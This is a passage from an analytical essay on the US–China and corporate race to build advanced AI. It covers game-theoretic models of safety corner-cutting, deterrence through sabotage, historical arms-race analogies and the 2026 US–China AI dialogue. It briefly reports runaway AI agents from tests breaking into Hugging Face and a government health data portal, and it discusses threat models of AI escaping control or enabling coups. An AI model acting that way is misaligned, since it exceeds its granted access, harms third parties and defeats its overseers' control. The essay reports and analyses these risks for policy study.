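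The premise that we will use the AI well gets the least attention, perhaps because everyone who makes the argument belongs to the "we". Courts, elections and a free press are real reasons to prefer some builders to others. But OpenAI's founders didn't trust one another with the resulting AI, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leaders of AI projects are among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

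### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that we and a rival are both trying to build a powerful AI and that one of us will succeed. We value the outcome at 1 if we build the AI and control it, *v* if the rival builds it and controls it, and 0 if nobody controls it, whoever built it. The value of *v* depends on how we feel about the rival. It might be 0.9 for a decent competitor, and it is 0 if we think the rival's victory would be as bad as losing control.

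If we race, we win with probability 0.7, and the winner's AI has a 0.6 chance of being under control. If we are cautious, we win with probability 0.4, but the chance of control is 0.8. All of these numbers are invented. The expected values are:

- racing: 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.42 + 0.18*v*
- caution: 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*) = 0.32 + 0.48*v*

Racing is better only if *v* is below 1/3. So to favor racing, we have to think that the rival's success would be worth less than a third of ours, not just less than ours.

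The result changes if racing does more damage to safety, or if the rival speeds up in reply.

| | *v* = 0 | *v* = 1/3 | *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Racing | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Racing, if the chance of control falls to 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Racing, if the rival speeds up and our chance of winning is only 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With a 0.4 chance of control, racing is worse than caution at every value of *v*. Even someone who can imagine nothing worse than the rival's victory (*v* = 0) should be cautious, because racing gives up too much control to justify the better odds of winning. At *v* = 0, racing is the better choice only if the chance of control is above about 0.46.

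One way to rescue the argument for racing here is to let *v* go below zero, as it would for someone who would rather have an uncontrolled AI than a permanent tyranny. With the chance of control at 0.4, racing is the better choice once *v* is below −1/9. Some officials might well think this way. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes an alternative to racing, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

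### How a race wears away safety

The example treats the chance of control as fixed, but each builder decides how careful to be, partly by watching the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to model this decision formally in an AI race.

1. Each team has some level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
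2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* is the *enmity* between the teams.

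The payoff 1 − *e* corresponds to *v* in the example. At an enmity of 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time, nothing goes wrong, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 0.595 and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. That is more than 0.5, so the team lowers its safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so.

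The cutting stops when a further cut gains nothing. Lowering *s* by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With *n* equal teams, that is ε/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

which here is 1/2. At this point, neither team can improve its result by changing its own choice alone, which is what game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. A team that cut its safety again, to 0.4, would see its expected payoff fall from 0.25 to about 0.24. So both teams end up with half of what they would have had at complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Neither wanted that.

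Under the formula, having five teams lowers safety to 1/5 and makes disaster 80 per cent likely. If there are two teams and they merely dislike each other, with an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety. Doubling µ instead has the same effect.

Having more teams can sometimes be safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

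This counts against the view that hurrying does little harm, and it also affects the premise about who builds the AI. In the model, a well-meaning team that believes its rivals are evil has a high *e*, so it takes more risks, which makes the fear of bad people with AI one of the causes of bad AI.

The model is deliberately crude. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, luck doesn't affect who wins, and nobody can call off the project. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success, which is strange if the disaster is human extinction. Later researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions and found less gloomy results.

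### Is it safer to know how far ahead the rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues' strangest result is that knowing more about the teams' skills can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if no team knows any team's skill, 1/3 if each team knows only its own, and 5/12 if all skills are public. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When all skills are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because a close second would otherwise overtake it.

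Emery-Xu and colleagues asked whether this depends on the best team always winning. They added luck through a number they call *decisiveness*. When it is low, a state that is behind may well win, and when it is very high, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, as in the older model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states are tempted to cut corners only if doing so changes who wins. Making information about the race public can reduce or increase the danger. If two states learn that they are far apart, both can relax, but if they learn that they are nearly level, both abandon caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, where enmity is 0.9, public information starts to increase the danger at a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a state roughly a 65 per cent chance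 of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals, who didn't know they were behind. These cases show that believing a rival is ahead is enough to start a race, but they illustrate the model rather than test it, because the researchers picked one for each combination of secrecy and distance.

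Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined what happens if the loser keeps going. When the losing state's tests can also cause a disaster, each side has less reason to be careful, because its own care prevents only part of the danger. With maximum enmity and both sides contributing equally to the risk, the level of safety they choose can fall by half. The premise that the first builder can stop the others therefore matters even before anybody has won, because contestants who don't believe it will take more risks.

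### When does self-interest favour restraint?

Many people who defend racing regard it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If they are right, appeals for restraint are useless unless someone can enforce it. Three recent models differ on whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race and deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe is. A catastrophe that strikes both sides whoever goes first gives neither a reason to go second.

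In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) get a different answer because in their model a state that pauses makes the world safer. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, while pausing carries no such risk. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat.

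Consider two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that the technology will work. Racing against a rival who has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. Count a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*. From Roussel and colleagues' formulas, we get three possibilities:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
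- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other is racing.

Only the first of these matches the usual pessimism. In the middle range, the states have a problem of trust, and treaties and inspections can help. When one state is well ahead, a fourth possibility is that the leader pauses out of prudence while the laggard races to overtake it.

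Anyone who takes extinction seriously would presumably put *C* far above 8.9, since it would mean losing everything either country values. But the decision depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers, and they acknowledge that those estimates are very uncertain. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

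States and companies can speed up, slow down and respond to each other over time, rather than choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh, who cite Amodei's call to pace the frontier, model two firms that continuously adjust their pace. In the model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate as research and institutions improve. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk generally rises as the gap between capability and threshold widens. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

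Which outcome they reach depends on the danger.

1. At low danger, the firms race.
2. At middling danger, they may either race or pace themselves, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety does.
3. At high danger, pacing is stable and a permanent race isn't.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, where the danger is in the middle range, two firms that start level would each get a value of 0.40 if both slowed down and 0.3448 if both raced. A firm that slows down against a rival that never will gets 0.3396, slightly less than if it had raced. So a company can truthfully say that it would prefer a slower industry and that slowing down alone would cost it money. Amodei and Altman have both said roughly this.

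The low-danger result is less comforting than it sounds, because firms that race forever move further and further above the safety threshold. The risk keeps accumulating, and in the long run a disaster is almost certain. The firms accept this because they care less about distant profits than about near ones. Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would restrain themselves more easily.

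Knowing a rival's progress also helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found it dangerous. In the Armstrong model, a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by cutting its safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival who speeds up by speeding up themselves, and that threat deters both from speeding up first. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies keep new models hidden for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh point out that outside evaluators with access to internal models would shorten this delay, which is a better argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators than the hope that they will catch every dangerous behaviour.

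The case for restraint therefore depends a good deal on whether one side's restraint reduces the total danger. It reduces the danger a lot if there are only two serious contestants and the leader sets the pace, but not at all if somebody equally careless will build the same system a month later. In the latter case, the race looks like the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

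### The case for a healthy lead

*Situational Awareness* probably makes the best case for racing, because Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of AI as well as about China. He argues that if the United States and China are level, neither can risk stopping to check its work, but "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could use some of its lead to do extra alignment research at the most dangerous moment, then use its strength to negotiate international safety rules. He also fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, a fear Rendall and colleagues consider reasonable.

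Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes a similar plan for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would scale up AI quickly, limit its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that joined. He hoped other countries would eventually find it better to join than to compete.

The older models partly support this. When skills are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the leader more cautious. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so at maximum enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead builds with a safety of 0.3, and one who is 0.8 ahead builds with a safety of 0.8.

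But that lead comes from being more skilled. A team that got ahead by skipping tests has gained no extra time for safety, because it took that time from the tests. The leader also has to be willing to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause and let its rival catch up if safety is not far behind. If safety is far behind, when a pause is most needed, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting.

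A big lead may also make the other side desperate. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) as finding that a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Aschenbrenner's proposal concerns a case of high enmity.

Rendall and colleagues object to other parts of the plan. It requires China not to attack before the United States reaches superintelligence, and then to give way or be overthrown at an acceptable cost. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner could reply that every alternative also involves trusting somebody, and that an American president at least faces courts and elections. This reply has some force, but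 it weakens as AI replaces the officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order.

### Can anyone win?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the race becomes more dangerous as the prize grows. The winner would gain a decisive advantage, but that prospect gives the losing country a strong reason to attack before the race is over. An AI powerful enough to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state might also be powerful enough to overwhelm its makers, and whoever did control it could overwhelm their own country's institutions.

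A government could escape this trap by taking the moderate view that AI gives a valuable but not decisive lead. That view makes a desperate attack much less likely, but it also removes the main reason to accept a serious risk of disaster to finish first.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied to plans like Amodei's in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks we are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a race to AGI would end in a machine that nobody controls. He proposes that countries compete instead over *tool AI*, meaning systems that do particular jobs and stay under human control. A country could, however, develop general AI secretly while claiming to build only tools. Tegmark answers that no government wants to lose control to a machine, so each has its own reason not to cheat. That is right if governments believe in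 the danger, which brings us back to Roussel and colleagues' *C*.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think even a very careful builder would have almost no chance of controlling the AI with present methods. Most researchers wouldn't go that far. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

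Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and otherwise accept the numbers in the invented example. Racing and caution both lose half their value, so whichever was better before is still better. The reason to prefer caution over racing is the belief that being careful improves the odds, and pessimism about AI isn't in itself enough. Pessimism does make a third option, not building the AI at all, much more attractive by comparison. The argument is then mostly about the first premise and whether anyone could enforce a ban.

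Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should work on safety, both alone and with China, and avoid provoking a race. Their paper isn't entirely independent support for the others, because one of them, Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the model of a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh separately reached a compatible result, assuming firms that care only about profit.

### Deterrence instead of victory

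Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a country doesn't need to win the race if it can prevent anyone else from winning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying.

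This appeals to people who fear a bad actor but don't trust the good ones either. It also assumes only that several powers can each stop the first builder, which is a more modest premise than the doubtful one that the first builder can stop everyone else.

It is far from clear that they could. AI progress is harder to measure than a stock of planes or missiles, even for the people making it. A cyberattack might fail or only delay the project. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government doing that over activity that still looks harmless. They add that a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. So the threat is more believable in a crisis than early on, when sabotage would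 be safest. A large share of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where a conflict is already possible for reasons unrelated to AI.

Sabotage is also aimed at a ruler who wants to dominate the world. It would do little about a company that accidentally loses control of its AI in a project nobody had thought worth attacking.

Rendall and colleagues would start with joint research on safety, a less dramatic step, because it raises the chance that whoever builds advanced AI first knows how to control it. Its appeal again depends on *v*. If a rival's controlled AI would be worth half as much as ours, we gain when the rival learns to control it. If the rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, we gain nothing, and if it would be worse, we are better off if the rival never learns. People who fear the AI itself therefore want alignment methods to spread to every laboratory, while people who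 mainly fear their enemies may want to keep the methods secret.

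## Is there really a race, and does talk of one create it?

The argument for building a good AI first depends on a rival trying to build the same kind of AI. For Americans that rival is usually China, but "the AI race" can mean several things. Companies are clearly racing one another, and the United States and China clearly compete over AI in general, but it is much less clear that both governments are trying to be first to AGI or superintelligence. The difference matters because a government might risk losing control of AI to stop a rival from dominating the world, but would be unlikely to take that risk for a larger share of the software market.

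### Companies and countries

The evidence for a race between companies is strong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that the leading AI companies are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI. They argue that this race "is being run between U.S. companies". The companies' behaviour fits that description. Anthropic reportedly doubled its development speed in the same year its chief executive called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's leaders complained that they had to make safety decisions without knowing what their rivals were doing.

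The two countries compete as well. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Even critics of the race story mostly accept that this competition exists. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls both the competition and the risks real, but thinks that describing the competition as a decisive race to AGI is incomplete.

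China seems to be behind, though not by much. After the September 2026 summit, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States still had an advantage but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 had already matched the Western frontier in 2024. They add that Chinese companies have set the world standard for openly released models.

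But being close behind is weak evidence of trying to be first. A May 2026 article in Lawfare points out that competitors quickly copy AI advances, reverse-engineer them or *distil* them (train a new model on an existing one's output). A company can stay near the front this way for much less than it costs to lead. If so, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a long lead and then use the time to work on safety.

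Funding figures suggest that Chinese laboratories have far less money to race with. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a large company like Alibaba can pay for AI with its profits instead of raising money.

### What China says it wants

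China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Transformer describes the AI+ Initiative as the country's most comprehensive AI strategy and reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all changed the world without giving one country permanent control of it.

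China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which can simply mean AI that is useful in many fields. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI.

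The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes a meeting in Tokyo where a Chinese expert gave a similar account. The expert said there was some interest in AGI, but that it wasn't driving Communist Party policy or the decisions of investors and local governments.

Chinese laboratories have more ambitious goals than these plans do. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But prominent Chinese scientists disagree about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, which would make buying more chips for chatbots the wrong way to win the race.

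Other people read the evidence about China differently. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as they approach AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

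Most of this evidence is compatible with either view.

| Evidence | If China isn't racing to AGI | If it is, or soon will be |
|---|---|---|
| The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI | The government wants AI throughout the economy | Governments don't always publish their most ambitious aims |
| The Five-Year Plan mentions paths to general AI | It is one cautious phrase in a long plan | AGI has entered national policy |
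| Heads of Chinese companies want AGI | They have much less money than American companies | The state could fund them later |
| The state hasn't pooled computing power | There is no crash programme | Chips are scarce, and pooling could come later |
| Officials reportedly told AI leaders to avoid the United States | They fear leaks or arrests | They treat AI as a strategic secret |

On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government isn't racing to AGI now. A hidden programme would be hard to rule out from published plans, but a very large one would need enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. But the government could change course fairly quickly, because China has capable laboratories whose leaders already want AGI.

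The sceptical case also comes from fewer independent sources than it might seem. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the essay in The Wire China and the study behind much of Transformer's article. He also wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote. The specialists Transformer interviewed give some separate support. For instance, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the Party still treats AI as a means to economic, political and social goals about five years away.

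American policy isn't entirely consistent with a race to AGI either. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Axios reported that senior Biden officials talked constantly of keeping China from getting there first. Under Trump, however, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Those sales make sense if the aim is market share, but not if a laboratory using the chips might build AGI and rule the world.

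### Who promotes the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. He suspects that some believe it and others exaggerate it for profit. Many of those who spread it would gain from the investment and lighter regulation they recommend.

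Transformer gives several examples. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". In its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected every request to competition with China.

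A motive to exaggerate doesn't make the threat false, since a company that sincerely feared China would lobby much the same way. The most damaging example of apparent exaggeration is from 2017, when Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was only a sales pitch.

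Companies were not the only source of the story. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces it largely to state actors and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. American alarm also began after China published its 2017 plan, so the alarm was at least partly a reaction to it.

### How a mistaken belief could come true

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of race talk from those of an actual race. Talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), such talk makes ethical precautions look like impediments and turns a project that countries might share into a contest. An actual race adds the danger that developers will cut corners on safety or that the rivals will fight each other.

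Talk could also produce the race itself, in roughly the following way.

1. American officials come to believe that China is trying to reach AGI first. Advances in AI are hard to count and easy to fake, so the belief may last a long time without good evidence.
2. They act on it by restricting chip sales, funding their own laboratories and loosening safety rules.
3. Chinese officials can see these measures, but they can't see that fear is the motive. The measures look like an attempt to keep China down.
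4. Chinese officials who want a national AGI project gain influence over those who want caution. China spends more and shares less.
5. Americans take the Chinese response as proof that they were right all along, and by now they may be.

There is some evidence for the earlier steps. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's talk of a race made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which each American restriction leads China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chip restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged innovation in China as to have held it back.

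None of this shows that China has reached the fourth step. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, whatever it plans to do with them, and one remark at a conference is weak evidence about a government.

Analysts can easily mistake China's reaction to American restrictions for evidence that it is racing to AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing, and then learns of a huge Chinese chip programme. If China were racing, the probability of such a programme would be 0.9. If it weren't, the probability would be 0.3 without American restrictions and 0.8 with them. An analyst who forgets about the restrictions will now think a Chinese race 56 per cent likely, because 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21) is about 0.56. An analyst who remembers that the restrictions give China another reason to build the programme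 will put it at 33 per cent, barely above the original 30, because 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) is about 0.33.

Whether a false belief about a rival can start a race also depends on the kind of contest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever it believes about the other. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, in which both governments would prefer restraint if they could count on each other. In that case, a false belief that the other side has started racing is enough to make a sensible government race too.

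Supporters of racing usually reply that China would race anyway. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes this defence as more common than the bolder claim that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. If the reply is right, American talk of a race does little harm. But supporters need evidence of what China would do if Americans held back, and China's present policy doesn't provide much. The best-supported conclusion is that race talk didn't create the rivalry between the two countries, but could turn a broad competition over AI into a race to build AGI.

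### The German bomb

Governments have raced against imaginary competitors before. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) discusses the two American examples mentioned above and applies them to AI.

German chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other scientists who had fled fascist Europe feared that Hitler alone would have an atomic bomb, and pressed the American government to build one first. That fear was the main motive of most of the scientists who campaigned for the project and then worked on it.

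Germany had a nuclear programme, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against rushing to build a bomb. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The historian Mark Walker puts the decisive moment a few months earlier, when the German army lost interest and gave up control of the main project. By either account, Germany had stopped racing for a bomb around the time the American effort became very large.

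Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to begin in 1942, given how little they knew. A small chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb justified a great deal of effort. But they complain that better intelligence might have shown that the sprint was unnecessary. The project took up 0.4 per cent of American economic output in 1944, and secrets that spies stole from it helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

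The project also outlived its original purpose. By late 1944, Allied investigators in liberated Strasbourg had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then because the reason for it had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan.

The mistaken belief helped start a race with the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally. It didn't draw Germany into a race, because Germany knew almost nothing about the secret American project.

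### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead for blackmail or a surprise attack. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged the belief. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The real gap favoured the United States, but its size is less certain. The count of four Soviet missiles in 1961 comes from the nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, who attributed it to a National Intelligence Estimate. The declassified estimate from that September gives 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg's figure may reflect later or more secret information, but even 25 launchers were far fewer than the alarmists had predicted.

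The US Army and Navy had been right to doubt the gap, but Belfield and Ruhl write that the government sidelined their dissent and kept the true state of the Soviet forces secret for years. They argue that the sprint hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

This case fits the theory of a self-fulfilling race somewhat better than the German one. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though it knew by then that there had been no gap. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. But Soviet engineers had tested such a missile before the American panic began, so Americans were right that the Soviet Union wanted these weapons, even though they were wrong about who was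 ahead.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Belfield and Ruhl chose two cases in which the fear of a race was mistaken, and they acknowledge that not every sprint is. American intelligence has also erred in the other direction. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, though analysts in Washington had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Belfield and Ruhl's cases therefore show that experts can wrongly believe in a race, but not how often that happens or whether it is happening now.

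Businesses have no use for an intercontinental missile, but they will pay for better AI whether or not a foreign government wants it, so ending the race between governments would leave most of the race between companies in place. AI also differs from the atomic bomb. Germany gave up on a crash programme to build one in 1942 and couldn't have caught up a year later by reversing that decision, whereas Chinese laboratories have stayed close enough to the leaders that a change of policy in Beijing might matter quickly.

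It is also hard to tell whether AI is easier or harder to watch than Soviet missiles were. Once satellites could photograph the Soviet Union, analysts could look for missile sites, but nobody can photograph an AI system's abilities. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American researchers can download and test them, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile. Researchers can learn from these tests roughly how good the published models are, but not what a laboratory has kept to itself or what the government plans to do next.

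Belfield and Ruhl dismissed warnings of an "AI gap" partly because the United States and its allies dominated chips, research and talent. They wrote in July 2022, before ChatGPT, and Chinese models have since come much closer to American ones in quality. Their warning about exaggerated threats still holds, but their confidence in the American lead needs newer evidence.

### The US–China dialogue

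If mistaken beliefs can start a race, direct talks are an easy way to make one less likely. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, and called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

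Trump decided that "super intelligence" was a better name for AI and said that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A Chinese spokesman kept calling the US-China talks an artificial intelligence dialogue. Trump's name for AI therefore doesn't mean that China has declared an interest in building superintelligence.

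The proposed agenda for talks between the US and China covers both of the fears that recur in American opinion polls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments could discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These dangers are easier to discuss than the danger each government sees in the other, because they threaten both governments and come from someone or something else.

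The incident channel might be most useful when nobody knows whether an attack was the work of people or of an AI acting on its own. If runaway agents from an American test broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the break-in would look to the victims like an American cyberattack. A quick warning might prevent retaliation if China believed it. Australia has already reported a breach of this kind, saying that an OpenAI agent got into one of its government's health data portals.

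The September agreement left most practical details open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, noted that it gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

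By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the dialogue had been established and that the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

This counts against the strongest claims about the damage race talk does. Earlier in 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. A few months later he was leading the talks with China. Years of talk about a race hadn't made cooperation impossible, though McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

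## Does fear of bad actors make the public want to race?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and that probably includes most of those who fear bad actors more than the AI itself. But most also think it at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Researchers don't seem to have measured directly whether fear of bad actors makes people want to race, though polls and one experiment provide some indirect evidence.

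### What people say about pace

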